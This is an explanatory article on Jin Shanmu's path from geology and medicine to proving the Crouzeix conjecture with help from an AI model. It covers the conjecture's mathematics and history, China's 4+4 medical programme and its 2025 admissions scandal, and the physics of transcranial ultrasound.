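# Jin Shanmu's path from geology and medicine to proving the Crouzeix conjecture

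## What the Crouzeix conjecture says and how it stood before 2026

Jin Shanmu, who signs his papers Shanmu Jin, is a neurosurgery resident and postdoctoral researcher at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. In July 2026 he posted a proof of the Crouzeix conjecture, a problem in matrix analysis that had been open since 2004. The key argument came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Yicai Global (2026) reported in August that Michel Crouzeix, the French mathematician who posed the problem, has checked the manuscript and believes it is correct.

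The conjecture concerns the size of the matrix produced by putting another matrix into a polynomial. A matrix here is a square table of complex numbers, with n rows and n columns. It turns each vector, which is a list of n numbers, into another vector.

### Matrices inside polynomials

One can add and multiply square matrices of the same size, so one can also substitute a square matrix for the variable in a polynomial. For p(z) = z² + 3z + 2, the matrix p(A) is A² + 3A + 2I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Such expressions arise whenever a computation applies the same matrix repeatedly. The exponential of a matrix, which is used to solve systems of linear differential equations, is a limit of such polynomials.

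The usual measure of a matrix's size is its spectral norm, ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The aim is to bound ‖p(A)‖ for a polynomial p without first computing p(A).

One way to bound ‖p(A)‖ uses the eigenvalues of A, the numbers λ for which A multiplies some nonzero vector, called an eigenvector, by λ. If A has n different eigenvalues, it factors as XΛX⁻¹, where Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the columns of X are eigenvectors. In a power of A the inner factors X⁻¹X cancel, so p(A) = X p(Λ) X⁻¹, where p(Λ) is diagonal with entries p(λ). *Crouzeix's Conjecture and Related Problems* (Bickel, Gorkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that ‖p(A)‖ is therefore at most ‖X‖·‖X⁻¹‖ times the largest |p(λ)|. But the factor ‖X‖·‖X⁻¹‖ has no upper limit. It grows as the eigenvectors come closer to pointing in the same direction, and some matrices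 do not have enough eigenvectors to form X.

The numerical range W(A) is the set of all values x*Ax, where x is a vector of length 1 and x* is its conjugate transpose. Each value is a complex number, so W(A) is a region of the complex plane. It contains all the eigenvalues of A, because x*Ax is an eigenvalue whenever x is an eigenvector. It is also convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, by the Toeplitz–Hausdorff theorem (Greenbaum and Overton, 2018).

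A region of the plane that contains the eigenvalues of A is a K-spectral set for A if, for every polynomial p, ‖p(A)‖ is at most K times the maximum of |p(z)| on that region. John von Neumann proved the classical result that the disk of radius ‖A‖ around zero is a K-spectral set with K = 1. But that disk can be much bigger than W(A), and a bound over a bigger region is weaker.

### The inequality and the matrix that attains it

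Crouzeix conjectured that W(A) is a 2-spectral set for every square matrix. Written out, the claim is

‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |p(z)|, with the maximum over all z in W(A),

for matrices of every size and polynomials of every degree. The left side involves a matrix that may be very laborious to compute. The right side only needs the values of an ordinary polynomial on a region of the plane. Bickel and colleagues note that the inequality for polynomials carries over to every function that is analytic inside W(A) and continuous up to its edge, because polynomials approximate such functions as closely as one likes.

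A simple example shows why the constant cannot be smaller than 2. In *Crouzeix's Conjecture*, Weisstein uses the 2×2 matrix A = [0 1; 0 0], which has a 1 in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, and the polynomial p(z) = z, so p(A) = A. This matrix sends the vector (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 0), which is never longer than the original and is exactly as long for (0, 1), so ‖A‖ = 1.

For the numerical range, x*Ax equals x̄₁x₂, the conjugate of the first entry of x times the second. On a vector of length 1, |x₁|² and |x₂|² add up to 1, so |x₁||x₂| is at most 1/2, with equality when the two entries are equally large. The product can have any angle, so W(A) is the full disk of radius 1/2 around zero, and the maximum of |z| on it is 1/2. The norm is 1, so the ratio of the norm to this maximum is exactly 2.

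The same matrix rules out any bound that uses only the eigenvalues. Both eigenvalues are 0, where |p| is 0, but ‖p(A)‖ is 1, so no constant multiple of |p| at the eigenvalues can bound ‖p(A)‖.

Normal matrices are at the other extreme, with n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. For them, X can be chosen so that ‖X‖·‖X⁻¹‖ = 1, and the norm of p(A) equals the largest |p(λ)|. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 has the segment from −1 to 1 as its numerical range, and ‖p(A)‖ is the larger of |p(1)| and |p(−1)|. Both points lie in W(A), so the ratio is at most 1. The conjecture is nontrivial only for non-normal matrices, and the bound with X already proves it when ‖X‖·‖X⁻¹‖ is at most 2.

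### What numerical analysts wanted from it

Much of the interest in the conjecture came from people who solve large systems of linear equations on computers. For a system Ax = b with millions of unknowns, direct elimination is often too slow, so they use iterative solvers, which improve a guess step by step. A widely used one is GMRES (the generalised minimal residual method). The residual is the vector b − Ax, which measures how far the equations are from holding. After k steps of GMRES, it equals p(A) times the starting residual, where p is a polynomial of degree at most k with p(0) = 1. GMRES picks the p that makes the residual shortest.

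An inequality of Crouzeix's type can use this to predict how fast GMRES converges. If p is a polynomial of degree k with p(0) = 1, then after k steps the size of the residual, relative to its starting size, is at most twice the maximum of |p| on W(A). The bound is useful when some such p stays small on W(A), which is impossible if W(A) contains zero, because p equals 1 there. Beckermann and Crouzeix (2013), in *Faber Polynomials of Matrices for Non-Convex Sets*, name error bounds for Krylov subspace methods, the family that includes GMRES, as a use for such estimates. They extended a known theorem on Faber polynomials, a sequence of polynomials determined by the shape of a region. The original theorem gives the bound 2 for these polynomials when the region is convex and contains W(A), and their extension covers regions that need not be convex.

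In a draft of *Numerical range and functional calculus in Hilbert space*, Crouzeix also applied his bound to the differential equation u″ + Au = 0. Here A is an unbounded operator, a kind of infinite matrix, whose numerical range lies inside a parabola. The bound makes it possible to define the cosine of t√A, which gives a unique solution. Such operators arise in convection–diffusion problems, and Crouzeix knew of no other way to prove that a solution exists.

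For these purposes, having some constant matters more than its exact value. Suppose the best polynomial's maximum on W(A) falls by a factor of three with every step of the solver. Lowering the constant from 11.08, which Crouzeix published in 2007, to 2 then cuts the predicted number of steps by about one and a half, of which the final reduction from 2.414 to 2 accounts for less than a fifth of a step. Felix Schwenninger of the University of Twente, who found another proof in 2026 with Emiel Lorist, told ter Denge in *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem* that the average person will not notice much of the result and that its value lies within mathematics.

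### The constant from 2004 to 2017

As Malman, Mashreghi and colleagues (2024) remark, it is not obvious that any finite constant works. Bernard and François Delyon proved in 1999 that one does, but their constant depended on the shape of the numerical range. In *Bounds for analytical functions of matrices* (2004), Crouzeix proposed that the constant 2 works for numerical ranges of every shape and matrices of every size. That paper included a proof for 2×2 matrices, according to *The Complete Crouzeix Conjecture in Dimension Three and the Clouâtre-Ostermann-Ransford conjecture* (Åhag, Czyż and Virtanen, 2026).

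Three years later Crouzeix had a universal constant, though a much larger one. It was 56 in the draft mentioned above and 11.08 in the version published in 2007, where he also posed a stronger, "complete" form of the conjecture for matrix-valued functions. Crouzeix (2016) called it surprising that such uniform bounds exist, since they depend on neither the size of the matrix nor the degree of the polynomial. Because they don't depend on size, the result also extends from matrices to operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

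The next big step took ten years. Crouzeix and César Palencia (2017), in the seven-page paper *The Numerical Range is a (1+√2)-Spectral Set*, lowered the constant to 1 + √2, about 2.414. Their preprint, *The numerical range as a spectral set*, is dated 3 February 2017. News coverage of Jin's proof has not always reported the origin of this result correctly. According to 凤凰网's *中国医生用GPT-5.6破解22年数学难题，Crouzeix本人确认正确* (2026), leading experts reached 2.414 after a hard week at an American Institute of Mathematics workshop in 2017.

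Let f be a function with |f| ≤ 1 on a smooth convex region around W(A). Crouzeix and Palencia used an integral along the boundary of the region to produce a second function g from the complex conjugate of f. They showed that |g| ≤ 1 on the region as well, and that the matrix S = f(A) + g(A)* has norm at most 2, where the star again means the conjugate transpose. So f(A) satisfies the desired bound once the correction g(A)* is added, and the difficulty is to remove it.

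A short algebraic argument, which Thomas Ransford and Schwenninger found soon afterwards, does this at a price. Choose f so that ‖f(A)‖ is as large as possible, and call that largest value C. Write T for f(A) and E for g(A), so that T* = S* − E. Substituting this for the second T* in the product T*T·T*T gives

T*T·T*T = T*T·S*·T − T*·(TET).

The left side has norm C⁴. The first term on the right has norm at most 2C³, because ‖S‖ is at most 2. In the second term, TET is the function f·g·f applied to A. That function also stays below 1 in absolute value, so TET has norm at most C by the choice of C, and the whole term has norm at most C². So C⁴ ≤ 2C³ + C². Dividing by C² gives C² ≤ 2C + 1, and the largest C that satisfies this is 1 + √2.

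### Evidence for 2, and the obstacle

By then little evidence suggested any answer other than 2. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture for one class of matrices after another. If W(A) is a disk, the bound follows from a theorem that Okubo and Ando published in 1975, long before anyone stated the conjecture. Among the proved cases, Bickel and colleagues list Jordan blocks (standard examples of matrices with too few eigenvectors), certain perturbations of them, and every matrix that is a multiple of the identity plus the product of a diagonal matrix and a permutation matrix. *Crouzeix's conjecture holds for tridiagonal 3×3 matrices with elliptic numerical range* (Glader, Kurula and Lindstrom, 2017) added a family of 3×3 matrices whose numerical range is an ellipse centred at an eigenvalue. As late as August 2025, Crouzeix and Greenbaum were reworking the case of weighted shift matrices in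 *A New Proof that the Numerical Range is a Complete 2-Spectral Set* (2025). These classes all have special structure, and even for 3×3 matrices the results covered only particular patterns of entries or particular shapes of W(A).

Computer searches looked at matrices without such structure. Overton (2021), in *Local Minimizers of the Crouzeix Ratio*, divided the maximum of |p| on W(A) by ‖p(A)‖ and used an optimisation program to minimise this ratio, varying the matrix and the polynomial together. A value below 0.5 would have refuted the conjecture. From starting points drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces occasional extreme values, the program found many different local minima between 0.5 and 1, and the smallest was always 0.5. The variety of minima makes this good evidence for the conjecture, but a counterexample could still exist at a matrix size or polynomial degree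 that nobody tried.

Ransford and Schwenninger (2017) showed in *Remarks on the Crouzeix-Palencia proof* that 1 + √2 is the best constant that the proof's central lemma can give, so the lemma alone could not prove the conjectured bound of 2 for all matrices. Malman and colleagues proved that some constant strictly below 1 + √2 is enough for each fixed matrix size, but the bound for all sizes remained 1 + √2.

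Later work traced the loss more exactly to m, the real part of x*f(A)g(A)x, where f is the extremal function from the argument above and x is a unit vector that f(A) stretches the most. Lorist and Schwenninger report in *A Solution to Crouzeix's Conjecture* (2026) that C is at most 1 + √(1 − m). The earlier methods guarantee only that m is at least −1, which gives 1 + √2 again. If m were never negative, the bound would be 2 and the conjecture would follow. When the region is W(A) itself, m is never negative for 2×2 matrices, but it is negative for some 3×3 matrices.

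## From a geology degree to neurosurgery training

Jin took a first degree in geology and then a doctorate in medicine, and he was still training as a neurosurgeon when he posted his proof of the Crouzeix conjecture.

This timeline comes from an entry in Baidu Baike, a user-edited Chinese online encyclopedia, as 凤凰网 reported it in August 2026. Jin began studying geology at Peking University in 2016 and joined a geological field trip in 2019 to the Southern Alps, which could mean the New Zealand range or part of the European Alps. In 2020 he moved into clinical medicine through Peking Union Medical College's "4+4" programme, which trains graduates of other subjects as doctors in four years. He became a postdoctoral researcher in neurosurgery in 2024.

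The steps in Jin's path are better supported than their dates. Alex Townsend, a Cornell University mathematician who was among the first to check the proof, has exchanged emails with Jin. He told the magazine China Newsweek that Jin studied geology as an undergraduate and later earned a medical doctorate, according to 网易's *协和医院医生，攻克22年数学难题* (2026). The magazine also names Peking University and the 4+4 programme, but it credits these details to "public information", which may well mean the same encyclopedia. Jin declined several interview requests from its reporters.

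His current position is the best documented step. Yicai Global reports both the research post and the residency, which is supervised specialist training for qualified doctors. Townsend and Anne Greenbaum, a University of Washington mathematician who also checked the proof, describe him the same way in SIAM News, the newsletter of an American applied mathematics society. *What Does the AI Proof of Crouzeix’s Conjecture Mean for Research Mathematics?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, summarises their account.

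The encyclopedia's dates are consistent with each other. A four-year degree that began in 2016 would end in 2020, and a four-year medical doctorate would then end in 2024. This makes the dates plausible, but the encyclopedia is the only source for the individual years and the field trip. None of these accounts explains why Jin left geology for medicine.

### His formal mathematical training

Jin wrote in an email to Townsend and Greenbaum that he had taken the basic mathematics courses for ordinary science students and taught himself everything else, according to 网易's *困扰数学圈22年的难题，居然被协和实习医生解决了？* (2026), an article by the AI news site 新智元. The article gets Townsend's university wrong, so it is not the most careful source. 凤凰网 reports the same statement but says Jin made it in an interview.

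Yicai Global likewise writes that Jin has no formal training in advanced mathematics, and Washington University in St. Louis says he has "relatively little formal mathematical training". These descriptions probably all come from what Jin told the two mathematicians, so they add little independent evidence, but his known degrees are consistent with his account.

The mathematics courses that Peking University required of its geology students in those years are unconfirmed. Science students at Chinese universities usually study calculus and linear algebra, and often some probability. Linear algebra at that level includes matrices, eigenvalues and diagonalisation. A student who has passed such a course can understand the statement of the Crouzeix conjecture and check by hand the 2×2 example that attains the constant 2.

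The earlier proofs also require complex analysis, for the integral in Crouzeix and Palencia's argument, and functional analysis, for the results on infinite-dimensional operators. Science students outside mathematics and physics seldom take courses in either subject. If Jin's account is complete, he had to teach himself what he needed of both or rely on the model for it.

When Townsend first saw the paper, he assumed that its author had systematic training in advanced mathematics, and Jin's actual background surprised him. But his first impression is weak evidence of how much mathematics Jin knew, because the paper's key argument came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

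### How the 4+4 programme works

Most of Jin's formal education after 2020 was in medicine, through the unusual 4+4 programme. Students at China's leading medical schools usually earn a medical doctorate through an eight-year degree that they enter straight from secondary school. The 4+4 programme admits people with a four-year bachelor's degree in another subject and awards them a medical doctorate after four more years. Both routes take eight years, but 4+4 students study medicine for only four of them.

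The model comes from the United States, where medicine is a graduate degree. Caixin's *Beijing Hospital Scandal Sparks Debate About Pilot Medical Degree Program* (2025) traces similar programmes in China to Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2002 and Zhejiang University in 2005. Peking Union launched its own in 2018. The first students entered in 2019, and the college has since taken about 30 a year from leading universities in China and abroad, according to Sixth Tone's *Trainee Faked Her Way Into Elite Chinese Hospitals, 19 Punished*. If the encyclopedia is right that Jin entered in 2020, Jin was in the second intake.

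The college wanted able graduates from many fields who had a real interest in medicine. Supporters of the model argue that school leavers often choose medicine before they are mature enough to know whether they want it, and that older applicants with other experience are better motivated. The college also wanted to bring other disciplines into medical research and practice, which was national policy too. In December 2024 the General Office of China's State Council (国务院办公厅) told universities to look for ways to train doctors with backgrounds in several disciplines.

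The intake was less varied than the programme's stated purpose suggests. Caixin describes the programme as open to graduates of any subject, but Sixth Tone writes that it normally required a science background. Both can be true if applicants could have any major but needed certain science courses. Of the 172 students the college admitted from 2019 to 2024, 54 (31.4%) had a degree outside biology. The other two thirds or so came from subjects close to medicine, so a geologist was in the minority that best fitted that purpose.

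To fit medical school into four years, the college merged basic science courses with clinical ones and changed its teaching methods and assessment. In *Reform and exploration of the “4+4” clinical medical talent training model*, Lu and Pan (2025), from the college's own Center for Medical Education, compared 4+4 students with eight-year students. Grades in individual subjects did not differ significantly, but the 4+4 students had slightly lower clinical ability and research output. They concluded that the quality of the graduates needed longer follow-up.

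According to the centre's figures, reported by Caixin, 95.2% of the 4+4 students passed the national licensing exam for doctors, compared with 98.5% of the eight-year students. The 4+4 graduates had published an average of 2.8 papers, compared with 4.1 for the eight-year graduates. The difference was partly due, according to the study, to their shorter time in medicine. Teachers saw strengths in international experience and interdisciplinary work, but found that clinical and research skills varied a lot between students. The students complained that crowded timetables left too little time for practical training.

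These numbers are not enough to establish whether the programme works. Only students who entered in 2019 and 2020 could have finished the four years by the end of 2024, which at the usual rate means about 60 graduates, so the gap in pass rates amounts to about two people. The college was also evaluating its own programme. Class averages can't be used to judge how well the programme prepared Jin in particular for research.

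### The debate in 2025

Few people outside medicine had heard of the programme until late April 2025, when a letter by a surgeon's wife began to circulate online. She accused her husband, who worked at the China-Japan Friendship Hospital in Beijing, of affairs with several colleagues, including a trainee doctor surnamed Dong who had graduated from the 4+4 programme. Attention soon moved to Dong's qualifications. Her first degree was in economics, and her research was scattered across several medical specialties.

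Some of the criticism concerned the admissions procedure and would have applied even without fraud. American medical schools require the standardised Medical College Admission Test, and the 4+4 programme had no equivalent. Its applicants also bypassed the entrance exams that China requires for other advanced degrees. Without a common exam, the college had to rely more on documents such as university transcripts, and Dong's transcript turned out to be false.

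China's National Health Commission began an investigation on 1 May and published its first findings two weeks later. Wang (2025), in *Misconduct costs doctors their licenses*, reports that Dong had falsified academic records to get into the programme and that her dissertation contained serious plagiarism. Peking Union revoked her degree, and the health authorities revoked her medical licence. The commission also found faults in the programme's admission criteria, supervision of clinical training, thesis review and ethics teaching.

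The final findings came out on 15 August. According to Sixth Tone, investigators found that Dong's aunt, a professor at the University of Science and Technology Beijing, had forged a transcript that credited her niece with courses in physics and chemistry, which made Dong look eligible. The aunt also arranged for a colleague to supply a master's thesis, which Dong submitted as her own doctoral dissertation.

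Some staff at the college and its hospitals overlooked problems in Dong's application and dissertation, and some used personal connections to move her between departments during her residency, Wang (2025) reports in *19 punished for role in medical admission case*. The authorities punished 19 people. Wang says they worked at nine institutions, while The Star's *China’s top medical bosses taken to task after doctor abandons surgery* (2025) gives the number as five. The vice-president who had been responsible for admissions and teaching at Peking Union received a serious warning, and the college's director of academic affairs lost that post. The college announced a new administrative head on the same day.

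The commission kept the programme but, together with the Ministry of Education, told Peking Union to specify which universities and subjects applicants may come from and to check their academic records more thoroughly. The college must also supervise clinical internships more closely and apply stricter standards to theses, including a second plagiarism check after the degree is awarded. These measures address the fraud fairly directly. The reforms that Wang and Sixth Tone describe do not include a common entrance exam, so they do not address that part of the criticism.

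The residency rules also changed. Graduates of the programme could previously take a shortened residency, although they had spent less time on medicine than eight-year students. All of them must now complete the standard three years. By the encyclopedia's dates, Jin had already finished the degree when the rule took effect, and it is not known whether it affected his own residency. He was still a resident in August 2026, two years after his postdoctoral post began, according to the encyclopedia.

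The findings that Wang reports concern Dong, the people who helped her and the officials responsible for the programme. They do not mention Jin.

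## Brain ultrasound through the skull and his use of AI in research

Jin's route from neurosurgery to mathematics began with transcranial ultrasound, a way to image or treat the brain through the intact skull. 凤凰网 and 网易 both report that he came across matrix analysis while trying to get ultrasound through the skull. Neither outlet describes the project or says whether it was for imaging or treatment. Both accounts probably derive from Jin's emails to Townsend and Greenbaum.

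The pilot study *Home-administered unfocused transcranial ultrasound in subjective cognitive decline and dementia* distinguishes ultrasound treatments by their intensity. High-intensity focused ultrasound kills tissue, for example in a tumour, by heating it. Medium intensity can open the blood–brain barrier, the lining of the brain's blood vessels that keeps most drugs out. Low intensity changes the activity of nerve cells without heating them. In all of these treatments, the sound must cross the skull, which weakens it, changes its direction and disrupts its timing.

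### What the skull does to sound

The skull turns some of the sound into heat, and its spongy middle layer scatters more of it. These losses increase with frequency. At 1 MHz, a million vibrations per second, only a fraction of the energy reaches the surface of the brain, according to the home-device study. The study's device therefore sends sound through the temple, one of the parts of the skull that sound passes through most easily. Even there, some people's bone is too thick for an ultrasound scanner to pick up a signal from any brain artery.

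Lower frequencies pass through the skull more easily but can't be focused as tightly. A focus can't be much smaller than half a wavelength, and the wavelength in soft tissue is about 3 mm at 500 kHz and 1.5 mm at 1 MHz.

The skull also reflects sound. Sound reflects wherever two materials differ in acoustic impedance, which is a material's density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. With round textbook values, bone has about 3.5 times the impedance of water, so a single boundary between the two reflects about 31% of the energy. The skull has an outer and an inner surface, and the waves that bounce between them add up or cancel depending on the thickness. In a simple model that treats the skull as a flat layer of bone that absorbs no sound, all the energy gets through if the thickness is a multiple of half a wavelength (2.8 mm in bone at 500 kHz). Midway between those thicknesses, only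 27% gets through.

*Transmission enhancement analysis of transcranial ultrasound system based on transfer matrix method* proposes using this effect by covering the skull with a material of the same impedance, in a thickness chosen so that all the sound passes at one frequency. For 5 mm of bone at 500 kHz, 0.6 mm would be enough if sound travels as fast in the material as in bone. The calculation is one-dimensional and ignores absorption. A real skull varies in thickness, so the covering would have to vary too.

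Sound travels faster in bone than in soft tissue, so it changes direction when it meets the skull at an angle. A wave that arrives at 20° from the perpendicular continues at about 40°. Beyond about 32°, the ordinary compression wave cannot enter the bone, although some of the energy can still cross as a sideways shearing motion. This limits how much the outer parts of a large transducer can contribute.

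### How a focus blurs

The change in speed also changes when the sound arrives. Sound travels at about 1,500 m/s in soft tissue and about 2,800 m/s in bone, so it crosses 2 mm of tissue in 1.33 microseconds and 2 mm of bone in 0.71 microseconds. Where the skull is 2 mm thicker, the sound arrives 0.62 microseconds early. That is nearly a third of a cycle at 500 kHz, where one cycle lasts 2 microseconds.

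That is a serious error for a focused beam. A focusing transducer has many small elements whose waves must reach the target in step. Two equally strong waves this far apart add up to only 56% of the full pressure, or 32% of the intensity. At 1 MHz, the same 2 mm of bone puts them 0.62 of a cycle apart, and the pressure drops to 37% of its full value. With 1,000 elements and completely random timing, the combined pressure would typically be about 32 times that of a single element, compared with 1,000 times if all the waves arrived in step.

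The error can also move the focus. *A deep-learning model for one-shot transcranial ultrasound simulation and phase aberration correction* (2024) warns that treatment may then be less effective or act on the wrong part of the brain. These timing errors are usually called "phase aberration", because a wave's phase is its position within its cycle. Unfocused treatment, such as the home device's, does not depend on a focus, but the skull still weakens it.

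The same errors affect ultrasound localisation microscopy, an imaging method that Rungta, Dancause and Provost (2026) worked on in *Automatic Aberration Correction for Transcranial Functional and Super-Resolution Ultrasound Imaging*. The method tracks tiny gas bubbles in the blood and maps the vessels from their positions, in finer detail than the wavelength would normally allow. If the skull distorts the echoes, the software puts bubbles in the wrong place or detects bubbles that do not exist. The finished map may then show a vessel twice or in pieces.

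### Correcting the delays

The remedy is to work out how early or late the sound from each element will be, and to fire that element with the opposite shift. Suppose that three elements send sound through a layer 10 mm deep, made up partly of bone and partly of soft tissue:

| Bone in the path | Travel time through the layer | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 5.43 µs | 0 |
| 6 mm | 4.81 µs | 0.62 µs |
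| 8 mm | 4.19 µs | 1.24 µs |

Without correction, three continuous 500 kHz waves of equal strength would almost cancel, with a combined pressure of 9% of the maximum. With the added delays, all three waves get through the layer 5.43 microseconds after the first element fires, so their pressures add up fully. The correction restores only the timing, not the energy that the bone absorbed or reflected.

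An error that is the same for every element does not harm the focus, because only differences in arrival time matter. Errors in thickness do more damage. If the scan shows the bone in front of one element as 1 mm too thin, the timing of that element's wave is off by about 0.31 microseconds, or 15% of a cycle at 500 kHz.

The usual way to find the delays starts with an X-ray computed tomography (CT) scan. Software converts the brightness of each point in the scan into a density and a speed of sound, and simulates how waves cross the skull. One simulation can supply all the delays if it runs in reverse, with a pulse that starts at the target and a record of when it reaches each element. Sound takes equally long in both directions, so the elements that the pulse reaches early must fire late.

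CT scans expose people to X-rays, which is harder to justify for healthy volunteers than for patients. *Classical and learned MR to pseudo-CT mappings for accurate transcranial ultrasound simulation* therefore compared three ways to make an artificial CT image from a magnetic resonance scan. Two used a deep neural network, a program that learned the conversion from examples.

Choosing a simulation method means balancing accuracy against speed. Chen Guowei, Wang Xue, He Feng and colleagues (2025), in the Chinese-language review *经颅聚焦超声仿真方法的研究和应用*, divide the methods into two groups. Numerical methods, which are widely used, divide space into small cells and solve the wave equation there, including scattering and diffraction. Semi-analytical methods, such as tracing rays through the bone, are less accurate but fast enough for clinics where time is short. Chen and colleagues think combining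 the two could improve both speed and accuracy, but they found little research on it.

Deep learning can also replace the simulation. TUSNet, the network in the 2024 paper on one-shot simulation, predicts both the pressure field and the corrections. According to the journal version, it takes about 0.02 seconds per two-dimensional slice. With its corrections, the focus was on average 0.59 mm from its position in a full wave simulation, and the peak pressure differed by 1.71%. The position error is small compared with a 3 mm wavelength, but both figures were measured against another simulation, so they don't include that simulation's own errors.

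A scanner can also estimate the correction from the echoes, without a model of the skull. Rungta and colleagues wrote their image reconstruction so that a computer can calculate how a small change in each delay would alter the image. The program then adjusts the delays step by step to improve the image. In monkeys, this removed duplicated vessels from three-dimensional maps. The method needs usable echoes, which are harder to get through a human skull because it is much thicker than a monkey's.

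### Where matrices come in

Each element of a transducer array sends a pulse in turn, while all the elements record the echoes. At a single frequency, each echo is a complex number whose absolute value is its strength and whose angle is its phase. The entry in row i and column j of the response matrix K is the echo that element i receives when element j transmits. An array of 1,000 elements gives a million entries.

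If a transmitter and a receiver swap places, the echo between them normally stays the same, so K is symmetric. Symmetry guarantees that a real matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors and is therefore normal, but K has complex entries, so it may not be normal.

Consider two elements at the same distance from one small reflector. If there is no skull in the way, all four echoes are equal, and in suitable units

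K = [1 1; 1 1].

Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, its eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and its spectral norm is 2. Now put 1.6 mm of bone in front of the second element only, and ignore the energy that the bone takes away. Sound crosses the bone half a microsecond faster than it would cross the same depth of tissue, which is a quarter of a cycle at 500 kHz. In complex numbers, a quarter-cycle shift means multiplying by i. The echo between the two elements crosses the bone once, so it picks up one factor of i. The second element's own echo crosses the bone twice and picks up i² = −1. The matrix becomes

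K = [1 i; i −1].

The square of this matrix is zero, so both eigenvalues are zero. But every echo is as strong as before, and the norm is still 2. The bone has changed a normal matrix into one as far from normal as a 2×2 matrix can be. In suitable coordinates it is twice the matrix [0 1; 0 0], so it also attains Crouzeix's constant.

Greenbaum (2009) explained in lecture slides on the conjecture that eigenvalues still determine in such cases whether the powers of the matrix eventually shrink to zero, but that the early powers can be much larger than the eigenvalues suggest. The matrix with the bone is an extreme case, since its first power has norm 2 and all later powers are zero.

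Delays can also be written as matrices. Delaying the second element by a quarter of a cycle multiplies its signal by −i, so the correction is the diagonal matrix D with entries 1 and −i. Applying D both when the elements transmit and when they receive gives DKD, which is [1 1; 1 1] again.

Researchers can find this correction from K without a CT scan, usually by studying the product K*K. In the example, K*K has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The eigenvector for 4 is (1, −i), and its entries give the phases with which the two elements should transmit so that their waves reach the reflector in step. The same calculation works for larger arrays if one reflector is much brighter than the rest, but a living brain often has no such reflector.

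The product K*K is always normal, even when K is not, and its eigenvalues are the squares of K's stretching factors. So this standard method avoids the difficulty that Crouzeix's inequality addresses.

Simulations involve a different matrix. A simple model stores the sound pressure at every grid point in a vector u, which obeys u″ + Au = 0, the type of equation to which Crouzeix applied his bound. Each row of A contains the square of the speed of sound at its grid point. If the speed is the same everywhere, A is real and symmetric in a simple model, and therefore normal. When the model includes a skull, the speed varies and A is usually not normal.

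Differences in sound speed alone have a mild effect. If the density is constant and nothing absorbs sound, one can choose the eigenvectors that make up X so that ‖X‖·‖X⁻¹‖ is at most the highest speed divided by the lowest, here 2,800/1,500, or about 1.87. The older bound with X and the eigenvalues is then at least as good as Crouzeix's. This guarantee does not extend to more realistic models, which include absorption and differences in density.

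Transcranial ultrasound could therefore easily have led Jin to non-normal matrices, but ordinary work in the field does not seem to need the conjecture's constant of 2. This fits 网易's account that he noticed the conjecture by chance while teaching himself matrix analysis. It is not known which matrices he worked with, if any.

### Jin's own ultrasound research

Searches for "Shanmu Jin" among open-access papers in the medical research index PubMed, on the preprint server arXiv and on the wider web found no medical paper by him. 凤凰网 and 网易 do not name one either. His research question, methods, data and results are unknown, as is his role in any larger team. He may have worked with patients, animals, skull samples or only computer models.

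He may still have published medical work, because papers in Chinese journals or behind paywalls would be easy to miss in such searches. Jin presumably also wrote a doctoral dissertation, but the news reports do not mention its subject.

The research materials Jin has released do not fill this gap. Those that 凤凰网 lists all concern the proof of the conjecture: the final paper, the prompt, successive drafts and the computer-checked version with an audit of its assumptions.

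The link between ultrasound and the conjecture rests on secondhand accounts of Jin's own explanation. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since he works in neurosurgery and the field uses matrices throughout. A paper or dissertation on ultrasound would let readers check which mathematical problem he had run into, and when.

### AI in his work before the proof

Even less information is available about whether or how Jin used AI in his medical research. 凤凰网, 网易 and Yicai Global write about his use of GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the conjecture, but they do not report that he used any AI tool in his ultrasound research.

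Jin probably had some earlier experience with AI. He adapted a prompt that OpenAI had used on another mathematical problem, so he must have known something about how people set up long AI runs before he started his own. He could have learned this over a few weeks or several years, while working on either mathematics or medicine. Networks such as TUSNet are common in transcranial ultrasound, but they are specialised programs trained on simulated or medical data, and using them would not have taught him how to direct a language model through a proof.

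## From self-taught matrix analysis to a first preprint in February 2026

Jin came across the Crouzeix conjecture while teaching himself matrix analysis during his ultrasound research. According to China Newsweek's article on 网易, he told Townsend that it fascinated him because it is fairly short to state and connects abstract operations on matrices with a shape in the plane. Neither this article nor the other news reports give dates for his first reading in matrix analysis or his discovery of the conjecture.

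He knew of the Crouzeix conjecture by 11 February 2026. On that day, five and a half months before he posted the proof, he posted the third version of *Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel Near the Numerical Range Boundary* (2026), a 36-page paper that states the conjecture on its first page. The listing on Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed, has no dates for the first two versions, but the paper's identifier begins with 202602, which suggests that they also appeared in February.

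Jin is the preprint's only author. He lists Peking Union Medical College Hospital as his affiliation and gives a Peking University email address, which supports the reports that he studied at the university. China Newsweek mentions no other mathematical preprint of his from before the proof, but he may have posted some.

### The kernel and why it is positive

The paper studies a matrix that depends on a point on the edge of a region. Let Ω be a convex region with a smooth boundary that contains W(A), and let σ be a point on that boundary. The outward normal n(σ) is the complex number of length 1 that points straight out of Ω at σ. The operator-valued Poisson kernel at σ is

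P(σ) = (1/π) Re(n(σ)(σI − A)⁻¹),

where the real part of a matrix M means (M + M*)/2. The inverse exists because all the eigenvalues of A lie inside Ω and σ does not. Jin leaves out the factor 1/π, and all the numerical values below do the same.

This matrix is positive, meaning u*P(σ)u > 0 for every nonzero vector u, or equivalently, all its eigenvalues are greater than zero. This is because a convex region lies on one side of its tangent line at σ, so every point z of W(A) lies strictly behind that line. The distance from z to the line is Re(n̄(σ − z)), where n̄ is the complex conjugate of n.

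A short identity carries this fact over to matrices. Write B for σI − A. Multiplying out gives

B* Re(nB⁻¹) B = Re(n̄B).

For a vector y of length 1, the number y*Re(n̄B)y equals Re(n̄(σ − y*Ay)). This is the distance from the tangent line to the point y*Ay in W(A), so it is positive. If u is any nonzero vector and y = B⁻¹u, the identity shows that u*Re(nB⁻¹)u equals y*Re(n̄B)y. This is also positive, because scaling y to length 1 doesn't change the sign of y*Re(n̄B)y.

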